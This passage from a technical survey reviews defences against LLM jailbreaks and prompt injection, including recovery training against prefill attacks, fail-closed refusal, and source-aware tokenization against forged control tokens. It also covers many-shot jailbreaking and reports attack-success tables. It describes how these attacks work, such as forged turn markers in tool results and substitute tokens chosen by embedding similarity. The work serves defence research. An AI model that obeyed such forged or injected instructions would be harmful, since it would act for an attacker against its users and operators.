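Half of the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used only 256 harmful requests. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Llama 2 wrote the answers to these before the training, so that this part of the loss would preserve its behaviour.

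Jiang and colleagues had also trained Vicuna to refuse after prefills, but their prefills contained only an agreement to help. Qi and colleagues use prefills that contain harmful content of varying length.

The table gives the percentage of attacks on Llama 2 7B that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4. Besides prefills, it covers GCG, which appends an optimised string to the request, and an attack that varies the sampling settings until the model gives a harmful reply.

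| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The other two attacks also work by getting the model past its usual opening, which would explain why deeper training weakens them too. GCG still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. After the training, the chat model's predictions kept differing from the base model's much further into the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues note that this difference alone would not prove the model safer, since it does not show which way the predictions moved.

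In the published version of their study, Qi and colleagues found that the model's usefulness hardly changed on the tests they ran. Its score fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, and changed by at most 1.3 points on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. None of these tests measures over-refusal. The researchers also warn that future adaptive attacks may get past the method.

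### What recovery examples cost

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested recovery-example training on five models as a baseline for their own method. They measured each model's average success rate against six jailbreaks, none of which was a prefill, and the share of 50 harmless XSTest requests it answered. They also ran MT-Bench, with a different judge from the one in the ChatBug experiment. Each cell below gives the figures before and after training.

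| Model | Jailbreak success (%) | XSTest answered (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 / 2.2 | 72 / 30 | 6.0 / 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 / 2.2 | 98 / 26 | 6.4 / 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 / 2.6 | 98 / 40 | 6.8 / 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 / 39.6 | 100 / 100 | 6.8 / 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 / 9.0 | 94 / 98 | 7.0 / 4.8 |

On the three models with the lowest XSTest scores, the training made jailbreaks much less successful but also made the models refuse most of the harmless requests. One of the three was Llama 2 7B, for which Qi and colleagues had found almost no loss. On Gemma 2 9B, the training changed refusals little, but average accuracy on six general tests of language understanding and reasoning fell from 67.5% to 51.4%. Coalson and Hong used public versions of the trained models where they existed and the recommended settings otherwise, so a developer who tuned the settings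 for each model might do better.

The training data probably causes the over-refusal. Alpaca's everyday instructions rarely sound dangerous, so the training includes few examples that would teach a model to distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only resemble them. *DeShortcut-Align* greatly reduced over-refusal by adding such examples to a different kind of safety training.

Recovery training can teach a model both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones after a misleading opening. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) follows an earlier method, RECAP, in adding misleading openings to the model's reasoning in half of the training data. A weakly aligned model writes unsafe reasoning for harmful requests, and an overly cautious model writes reasoning that leads towards refusal for harmless ones. The model in training has to override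 both, which should teach it to reconsider the request rather than refuse whenever an opening looks strange. However, the same procedure generates the training and test openings, so good test results would not show that the model can recover from other kinds of opening.

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tries to get the same benefit by training a model to adopt a safe role instead of only imitating refusals. On most of the models tested, prefills raised the attack success rate much less after this training than after ordinary fine-tuning, and the models answered more of the harmless XSTest requests.

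### Harmful continuations among the top candidates

Training on recovery examples makes a model likely to refuse after a harmful opening, but it does not control which tokens rank just below the refusal. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) found that harmful continuations stayed among the top candidates for the next token in models trained this way.

Training can leave a harmful token highly ranked because the loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable, regardless of how the remaining probability is distributed. If the first token of the refusal has a probability of 97%, a harmful token with a probability of 1% can still rank second in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Ordinary sampling will rarely pick that token, so this matters little for a hosted service that controls the sampling. But someone who runs an open-weight model can change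 the sampling to select the harmful token, and the paper shows that harmful content remains obtainable.

The proposed remedy is to train for the right ranking as well as the right probabilities. A method called PRESTO ("prefill attention stopping") does this indirectly by regularising the attention that the model gives to the tokens of a harmful prefill. Reducing that attention leaves more for the request and the template, which should bring the model's prediction closer to the one it would make at the start of a reply, where ordinary safety training has its strongest effect.

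PRESTO reduced the mean StrongREJECT score, which rates how far an answer helps with a harmful request, by a factor of up to 4.7 when the researchers exploited the weakness on three open-weight models. This ratio does not show how much harm remains, because a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 and one from 0.094 to 0.02 would both be reductions by a factor of 4.7.

PRESTO's penalty applies to harmful prefills, but a model might learn from it to disregard prefills in general. That would interfere with legitimate uses, such as when a developer supplies the first characters of a data format and needs the model to attend to them.

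### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong's own method addresses a different weakness, which is that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. Researchers usually estimate this direction from average activations, much as Leong and colleagues built their probe. In one of Coalson and Hong's tests, the four models gave harmful answers to at most 2.5% of harmful requests without any attack. When they removed the direction from the activations, the rate rose to between 60% and 92%. They call such a model fail-open because when one part fails, the whole mechanism stops refusing. In a fail-closed model, other parts would still produce the refusal.

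The training repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments.

1. A search finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. The trainer builds an operation that removes this direction and all those found earlier. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, the operation changes each activation $h$ to $h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$.
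3. The model trains to refuse harmful requests while this operation is active at every layer and token. On harmless requests the operation is off, and the loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

The model can lower its loss on harmful requests only by learning a way to refuse that uses none of the directions removed so far. This worked on Llama 3 8B, where removing all ten directions after training raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When training removed only the latest direction each time, removing all ten afterward raised the rate to 97%.

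The six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across the five models, compared with 11.1% after training on recovery examples. Llama 3 8B still answered 92% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 26% after recovery training. Part of that advantage probably comes from the training data, which included 200 other XSTest requests.

Prefills were a harder test because the training contained none. Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Averaged over the five models and all lengths, the attack's success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It was at most 5.5% on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B, but stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama 3 8B, which accounts for about four fifths of the remaining average.

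Fail-closed training also worked best against jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B, where they succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average. Robustness to jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to robustness to prefills. Leong and colleagues found that Llama 3 relies heavily on the template region to decide whether to refuse, which might explain the difference. If all the new routes to refusal act before the reply begins, having several does not help once someone else has written the opening. Coalson and Hong did not test this explanation, but they conclude that some models may still need training on prefills. In this test they compared their method only with undefended models, so the results do not show whether recovery examples would have protected Llama 3 better.

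### INSEP's separate pool of openings

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, combined recovery training with a defence against people who edit a model's weights. Their main target was abliteration, in which someone estimates the refusal direction and permanently removes it from the weights. The training makes harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart along that direction, so that removing it no longer stops the model from refusing. The full loss is

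$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_d \frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda_c \mathcal{C}(\theta) + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}(\theta).$$

Here $d$ measures how well the direction separates the two kinds of request, and $\theta_0$ are the model's parameters before training. $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the original model's refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ keeps its answers to harmless requests. $\mathcal{P}$ is the recovery term, which trains the model to refuse after a compliant opening. The $\lambda$ values weight the terms.

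For $\mathcal{P}$, the trainer draws an opening at random from a pool of 86 each time it uses a harmful request. These openings vary in tone and layout, and the test uses different ones. This makes the test more informative than one that reuses the training openings, although both sets consist of short phrases that agree to help. Refusing could still be harder after a long stretch of harmful content, as in the tests of Any-Depth Alignment.

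The researchers scored the harm in replies from 0 to 1 with a StrongREJECT classifier. Averaged over eight open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, INSEP lowered the score under prefill from 0.339 to 0.036. Latent adversarial training, an older method that perturbs a model's activations during training, reached 0.003. But one of the models trained that way refused 87% of harmless requests, and the method gave little protection against some weight edits. INSEP caused far fewer needless refusals. Its worst result was on Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless requests from two over-refusal tests.

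Brugere and colleagues also measured the effect of the recovery term. On Qwen2.5 7B, the harm score under prefill was 0.101 without a defence, 0.062 with INSEP without the recovery term, and 0.022 with the full loss. The other terms supplied about half of the reduction. The recovery term also helped against weight editing. Removing it raised the harm score under plain abliteration from 0.052 to 0.270.

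Adding the recovery term to another method, ReFAT, reduced the harm score under prefill by more but left it higher. ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is missing. On the same Qwen model, it had raised the score to 0.532, which shows that a defence against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to another. The recovery term lowered the score to 0.199, still about twice that of the undefended model. A third method, ART, already trained on harmful openings but scored 0.302, so training on openings does not guarantee protection.

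In both INSEP's tests and Coalson and Hong's, the model continued the reply in the usual way after the opening. The results therefore provide little evidence about the weakness that PRESTO addresses, which is that harmful tokens rank just below a refusal.

### Imitation, reasoning and preferences compared

Recovery examples change the training data, but the training method also matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse. The first was ordinary imitation of safe answers, the second was imitation of answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and the third was ORPO, a form of preference training that compares a good answer with a bad one.

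Each cell in the table gives the percentage of WildJailbreak jailbreak prompts that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| Preferences (ORPO) | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

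Preference training gave the strongest protection on every model. Reasoning caused the fewest needless refusals on Gemma and Qwen, but more than a third of the jailbreaks still worked. The comparison is not perfectly even, because preference training needs pairs of answers and so used 11,179 requests, while the other methods used 20,000.

The researchers wanted three properties: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, safety that does not reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three. On Gemma, imitation and preference training both spread refusal evenly over the components they examined and produced many needless refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem suggest that the even spread and the needless refusals are connected. Coalson and Hong's results show that a model can have redundant refusal without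 many needless refusals, at least when its training includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Making a model's refusals easy for developers to correct also conflicts with securing open-weight models. If a small edit can correct the refusals, anyone with the weights may be able to remove them just as easily.

### Open-weight models today

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. They tried many prefills for each request and counted the request as a success if at least one produced an answer that two judge models both rated as seriously harmful. Nearly every request succeeded on most of the large recent models, and 75% succeeded on the most resistant of them, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

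A company that hosts a model can stop accepting prefills, but the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on training, which its users can undo. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on harmful data for 100 steps, with and without their defence, INSEP. The harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it, and none of the six other defences they tried did much better.

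## Removing control tokens from input at the tokenizer

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop a web page from using forged role markers to imitate a more trusted speaker. The server's operator can defend against this by changing the tokenizer so that outside text never becomes a control token. On Llama 3.1 8B, this change cut the success rate of a standard injection attack from 98% to 40%, but an attacker who searched for substitutes for the markers raised it again to 92%.

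### One marker, two encodings

A chat model's tokenizer first finds strings that match a table of reserved markers and replaces each with its control token, then splits the remaining text into subwords. The first step is necessary because the chat template is text, and its markers have to be converted into control tokens. But serving software usually inserts the messages into the template before the tokenizer runs, so the tokenizer also converts any markers that a user typed.

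Without the first step, the tokenizer splits the same characters into subwords. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the twelve-character marker that starts a turn becomes either one control token or six subwords. Both encodings decode to the same text, so the request and the server's logs look the same in either case. Whoever runs the tokenizer decides which encoding the attacker's characters get. Zhan and colleagues checked six markers in vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, and it turned all six into control tokens in both user messages and tool results.

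In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) passed on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that parsing control tokens from input text invites attacks like SQL injection. Willison expected Hugging Face's function for applying a chat template to handle this correctly, but wanted someone to confirm it. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models. By default, every one of them turned a typed marker into a control token, and 99.6% also did so through the template function.

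### The settings and their defaults

Two widely used tokenizer libraries let the operator choose what happens to marker text, and their defaults differ.

| Library and setting | What happens to text that matches a control token |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, default | becomes the control token |
| Hugging Face, `split_special_tokens=True` | becomes subwords, if the token is flagged as special |
| tiktoken, default | raises an error |
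| tiktoken, `disallowed_special=()` | becomes subwords |
| tiktoken, `allowed_special="all"` | becomes the control token |

Hugging Face added its option in August 2023 and leaves it off by default, according to its *Tokenizer* documentation page. OpenAI's tiktoken library is stricter by default. According to a comment in its source code, people can use special tokens to trick a model, so the library stops when it finds one in the text unless the programmer has specified how to handle it.

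Stopping with an error is safe but inconvenient. In *Disallowed special token found*, a programmer posting as krzysztop could not use a coding assistant on a project about language models because the project's files quoted the markers. Encoding the text as subwords avoids that problem, and torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, uses tiktoken that way.

### Measuring what a control token is worth

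A forged marker could help an attacker because of its text or because of the control token it becomes. Most earlier experiments changed both together. Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the tokens.

The experiment used InjecAgent, a test set in which an agent reads a tool result containing a hidden instruction. In *direct harm* cases the instruction is to call a harmful tool, and in *data stealing* cases it is to send away the user's data. The forged text appears to end the tool's turn, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then reopens a user turn. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool next. Each case ran under three conditions with identical text.

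- *Reserved*: the forged markers become control tokens, as they do by default.
- *Split*: the forged markers become subwords.
- *Matched*: the forged markers become control tokens, and the prompt is as long as in Split.

The third condition is needed because splitting the markers has two effects. It removes the control tokens, and it also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer. An unusual sequence of tokens can change a model's behaviour even when the text is the same, so a difference between Reserved and Split could come from the extra tokens. In Matched, the researchers added the same number of tokens by cutting ordinary words near the start of the tool result into smaller pieces. They call the remaining difference the identity gap, where ASR is the attack success rate:

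$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{Split}).$$

The table shows success rates as percentages of 400 cases of each type, and the gap in percentage points. In the *Plain words* column, the attacker wrote role labels such as "System:" instead of markers. GLM-4.5 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Seed-OSS from ByteDance.

| Model | Attack | Plain words | Reserved | Split | Matched | Gap |
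|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 84.8 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 98.2 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 99.5 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 71.5 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 92.3 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 65.5 |
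| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 85.0 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 76.9 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since Matched stayed within 1.7 points of Reserved throughout. On three of the four families, most of the attack's success came from the control tokens. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the split markers did worse than plain words.

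The result is fairly solid, even though the serving software is not perfectly repeatable and between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes flipped between identical runs. Each comparison was therefore run three to five times, and a gap was accepted only if it was statistically significant in every run. Seven of the eight comparisons met this standard, and the exception was data stealing on Qwen3-8B. There was still a gap of more than 40 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS when the extra tokens were moved right next to the marker.

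The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, at 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. In this benchmark an agent works through a whole task, and an attack counts as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack on Llama 3.1 succeeded 22.5% of the time with control tokens and 6.7% with split markers. The attack fails more often on AgentDojo even without a defence, so a defence has fewer successful attacks to prevent.

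### Why Qwen3-8B differs

Splitting the markers barely helped on Qwen3-8B. The split attack still succeeded in 75.3% of direct-harm cases, compared with 20.4% for plain words, so most of the attack's effect came from the text of the markers. To check this, Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, which changed neither its length nor its number of tokens. This lowered the success rate by another 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed it by less than 10 points on every other model, so Qwen3-8B evidently responds to the spelling of its own markers even when they are split.

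The model recognizes a turn marker split into subwords largely by reasoning. Switching off its chain of thought made the attack with control tokens slightly more successful, but reduced the split attack's success rate from 75.3% to 35.8%, so the gap between the two grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. The model seems to accept a new turn immediately when it sees a control token, but with subwords it has to infer from the text that a new turn has begun, and reasoning gives it the opportunity to do so. The gap also grew on Qwen3-32B, from 17.6 to 34.7 points.

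The gap on Qwen3-8B also depends on the forged dialogue. One alternative dialogue succeeded about 94% of the time however the tokenizer encoded the markers, while another showed a gap of 18.8 points. An attacker would choose the first, and the defence does not reduce its success rate.

An earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues found no effect of splitting on this model. They measured the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool once it had started to write a tool call, which went from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that result on their own cases and explained it as a ceiling effect, because the probability was above 99% in every case that met the earlier study's conditions. On Llama 3.1, the same measure fell by 40 percentage points.

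### Replacing a single vector

A model receives each token as an embedding, or input vector, rather than as text. It learns these vectors in training, and tokens that play similar roles often have similar vectors. A control token's advantage in an attack should therefore come from its vector. To test this, Zhan and colleagues kept the token sequence unchanged and overwrote only the vectors at the forged markers. The table gives attack success in per cent on all 510 direct-harm cases.

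| Vector at each marker | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The control token's own | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| Another control token's | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| The most similar ordinary token's | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| The average of the marker's subword vectors | 76.9 | 58.4 |
| No replacement, marker split into subwords | 78.2 | 39.8 |

On both models, the vector of an unrelated control token worked about as well as the right one, so the particular token hardly matters as long as its vector resembles those the model has learned to associate with a turn boundary. On Llama 3.1, the vector of an ordinary vocabulary entry fully restored the attack. Although an attacker cannot overwrite vectors on someone else's server, anyone can type an ordinary vocabulary entry, so this result suggested that removing control tokens might not be enough.

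### What instruction tuning adds

The preference for genuine control tokens comes from instruction tuning. Zhan and colleagues compared three chat models with their base models. Base models do not end their turns properly, so the researchers could not count successful attacks. Instead, they used logits, the raw scores a model gives candidate tokens before converting them to probabilities. For each prompt, they subtracted the logit of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool, then compared this margin between Matched and Split.

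| Model | Gap in the base model | Gap after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

A positive number means that control tokens favoured the attacker's tool more than subwords did. All three chat models showed a clear preference of this kind, but no base model did. Zhan and colleagues suggest that chat models learn this preference because control tokens appear in training only where a real turn begins or ends. A model can then treat a control token's vector as reliable evidence that the speaker has changed.

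Instruction tuning teaches a model to rely on control tokens to identify who is speaking. This helps in ordinary use, because the tokens let the model distinguish the developer's instructions from a web page, but it also makes a forged token more useful to an attacker. More instruction tuning of the usual kind is unlikely to fix this, because well-formed conversations never contain a control token that misidentifies the speaker. Relying on these tokens is safe only if the software around the model guarantees that outside text cannot produce them.

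The comparison covers only three pairs, two of them from the same family. It measures just the preference for control tokens over subwords, so it does not show whether chat models are easier to hijack overall than base models.

### Markers that the option leaves intact

Hugging Face's option offers only part of that guarantee. Developers can add tokens to the vocabulary with or without flagging them as special, and the option splits only the flagged ones. Many developers leave the flag off for tool-protocol tokens, which mark the start and end of a tool call, a tool's result or a block of reasoning. This is possibly because software often drops special tokens when it converts a model's output back to text, and an agent framework needs the tool markers to run the call.

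Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 of the models, the option leaves intact at least one tool-protocol token that an attacker could insert. The number of such tokens ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. Operators who turn the option on get no warning about these tokens.

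Yang and colleagues also found in their audit of 256 tokenizers that, with the option on, 56.6% still turned at least one typed marker into a control token. The share was 84.7% for Qwen's models and 72.2% for DeepSeek's, while none of the 16 tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI did this.

The tokens that this option misses separate a tool's output from everything else, and an outside attacker's text usually arrives in tool output. Forging them is a weaker attack than forging a system turn. When Zhan and colleagues built an attack from unflagged tokens alone, its success rate was 18 to 51 percentage points lower than the original's. Using control tokens instead of subwords still raised the attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points on all four models they tried, and Hugging Face's option would not remove any of that advantage.

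### An encoder that knows where text came from

The remedy that Zhan and colleagues propose is to encode trusted and untrusted text separately. Their source-aware encoder works as follows.

1. The server keeps track of which parts of the prompt come from outside, such as tool results.
2. It encodes the trusted parts, including the template, in the usual way.
3. It encodes each untrusted part with a copy of the tokenizer whose table of reserved markers is empty.
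4. It joins the resulting token sequences.

In the last step, the server has to join tokens rather than text. If it rejoined the text and ran the normal tokenizer over it, the forged markers would become control tokens again.

Writing $E$ for the encoder used on untrusted text and $C$ for the set of control tokens, the aim is

$$E(t) \cap C = \varnothing \quad \text{for every text } t.$$

An empty table achieves this because the tokenizer then cannot convert any string into a control token, so nobody has to list the spellings an attacker might try. Yang and colleagues, who arrived at nearly the same design, tested 16,415 variations on real markers. Of these, 27.3% produced a control token by default, 5.1% did with Hugging Face's option on, and none did with the team's own encoder.

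Their version needs less bookkeeping. It renders the template with a placeholder for each message, turns the template's own markers into control tokens, and encodes everything else with the empty table. The server then treats all message content as untrusted, including the user's.

Programmers who improvise may skip the tokenizer's outer layers and call its subword algorithm directly. Zhan and colleagues found that this drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. These errors can go unnoticed because the output looks correct on the plain markers that a programmer would probably test. Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has five tool tokens in the base vocabulary and not in the table. For such models, the encoder looks for the shortest way to split the text without using the forbidden tokens. Such a split always exists because the vocabulary contains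 every single byte.

The source-aware encoder barely disrupts ordinary use. It changed no token in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. Agents completed 69.0% of their tasks with it and 64.9% without it, a difference within the noise because the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. The encoder also passes every character to the model, unlike defences that strip or escape markers in the text. When Yang and colleagues asked five models to copy, count or edit markers quoted in a message, the models got 59.9% right with the source-aware encoder, 8.5% with the standard tokenizer, and 2.2% when a filter had deleted the markers.

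An operator has little reason not to adopt such an encoder, but it blocks only forged control tokens. It does not stop attacks that prefill the model's response or omit the chat template, and it cannot help if a service accepts token IDs directly from callers.

### Against an attacker who adapts

The gap of 58 points on Llama 3.1 makes the defence look very strong. But it compares one fixed attack with and without the defence, and no sensible attacker would keep using real markers after the defence had made them worse than plain words. A fairer measure lets the attacker choose the best attack $a$ from a set $A$ in each situation:

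$$V = \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}(a) - \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{defended}}(a).$$

Zhan and colleagues measured this in two ways. In the first, the attacker could choose among six simple respellings of the markers, fixed in advance. In the second, the attacker searched 115 to 133 candidates per model, including misspellings, look-alike characters, and ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to the control token's. The researchers picked the best candidate on one set of cases and tested it on another. The table gives its success rate on direct-harm cases, in per cent.

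| Model | No defence | Defended, six respellings | Defended, search | Removed after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 | 1.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 | 12.2 |

For Llama 3.1, the estimated benefit of the same defence depends almost entirely on the attacker. It is about 58 points (97.8 − 39.7) against the fixed attack, about 45 (98.0 − 52.8) against six respellings, and about 6 (98.0 − 92.2) against the search.

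On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the winning candidate replaced each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar vector, as the vector experiment had suggested. The result does not look like a template, so a filter that searches for text resembling markers would probably miss it. Blocking the similar tokens too would remove ordinary vocabulary from the pages an agent reads, and the attacker could switch to the next most similar tokens.

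The search also ran each candidate only once on 110 direct-harm cases, so a more persistent attacker might do better. Finding tokens with similar vectors requires the model's weights, which would be an obstacle to attacking a closed model. Zhan and colleagues tested only open-weight models, whose weights are available.

### When other instructions already protect the model

Experiments by Yang and colleagues differ on when the encoder is useful. They placed the injected instruction in material that a user had asked the model to process, such as a passage to classify, and counted an attack as successful if the model printed the attacker's string. When the system message contained only the task, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with control tokens and 92.8% with subwords, averaged over five models. An instruction without any markers succeeded 62.4% of the time, so imitating a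 turn boundary with subwords added about 30 percentage points, and using control tokens added only 7 more.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the control tokens made a difference of less than one point in that test, compared with 58 in Zhan's, probably because of where the text was placed. A user's message already has some authority, so a forged user turn adds little, whereas text in a tool result has almost none, and a forged marker can make the model treat it as a system instruction.

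Control tokens mattered more when the system message warned the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table shows attack success in per cent with that warning.

| Model | No markers | Misspelled markers | Forged turn, control tokens | Forged turn, subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 54.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
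| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0 | 23.0 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain injections but hardly any forged turns with control tokens. With the encoder, an attacker who switches to the best remaining attack in the table succeeds about 54% of the time on Llama, down from 98.3%, and about 23% of the time on Ministral, down from 99.0%. On Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss, the encoder doesn't lower the attacker's best success rate, because injections without control tokens already work at least as well. Yang and colleagues did not search for ordinary tokens with vectors similar to those of control tokens, so the gains on Llama and Ministral may also shrink against an attacker who does.

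The encoder worked best against forged tool results. On Qwen3.8 27B, these attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time with the standard tokenizer and 14.5% with the new one. Adding the warning lowered the rate with the new tokenizer to 0.7%.

The encoder made one attack, the forged system turn, more successful. Without the warning, its success rate rose from 46.9% with control tokens to 68.0% without them, and on Llama from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues point out that once the markers are ordinary text, the injected instruction stays inside the user's current turn, where the model is more likely to act on it. The change gives attackers no new advantage on Llama, because forged user turns already worked every time. But an operator who tested only forged system turns would conclude that the defence does harm.

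## Cleaning, escaping and rendering input before it reaches the model

Many developers use a model through a provider's interface and cannot change its tokenizer, but they can change the text before they send it. Input normalisation means altering untrusted text so that it cannot pass for part of the template. Researchers have tested three methods: deleting role tags, escaping their characters as a website would, and rendering the text as an image. Deleting tags stopped most attacks of one kind, but stopping the rest required training. Escaping did not change some template formats. Rendering text as an image made prompt injection much less successful on several models, but a search for better attacks reversed nearly all of that gain on one of them.

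### How many-shot jailbreaking scales

A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt that contains a long invented dialogue, in which an "assistant" answers one harmful question after another, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. Each invented exchange is called a shot. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, if a prompt lists twenty English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word. In the same way, a model that has seen a hundred harmful questions answered tends to answer the next one.

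The attack became practical in 2023, when the longest inputs that models accepted grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that it failed completely on Claude 2.0 with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. They also found that its strength follows a power law. For a prompt with $n$ shots,

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

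The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and falls towards zero as that answer becomes certain. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how fast extra shots reduce it, and $K$ is a floor. If $K$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of shots halves the left side. When $K$ is zero, plotting the logarithm of the left side against the logarithm of the number of shots gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

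A defence that only raises the starting level $C$ forces the attacker to write a longer prompt. To make extra shots useless, a defence has to bring $\alpha$ close to zero. Ordinary safety training raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to attacks of up to ten shots, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, but this also raised only $C$. They concluded that none of the fine-tuning they tried gave lasting protection.

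### Stripping tags and training on imitations

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result on Llama 3.1 8B by combining training with tag stripping, in which whoever hosts the model deletes any user and assistant tags from a message before putting it into the template. An attacker who expects this can invent other tags, so the researchers tested stripping against attacks that used plausible imitations, chosen at random for each prompt.

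They fine-tuned the whole model on about 4,000 examples. The attacks among them had 8 to 65 shots, in which the invented assistant either answered harmful questions or insulted the user. Half of the attacks used the model's real tags and half used imitations. Each attack ended with a proper reply, either a refusal or a polite answer, and the training loss covered only that reply. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, added so that the model could still chat and learn from examples.

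The table gives the slope of the fitted line for four sets of attacks. A negative slope means extra shots make the bad answer more likely, and a slope of zero means they have no effect. The first harmful set and the insults come from the same sources as the training attacks, while the other two come from elsewhere.

| Model and tags | Harmful 1 | Harmful 2 | Harmful 3 | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
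| Original, real tags | −0.056 | −0.032 | −0.036 | −0.057 |
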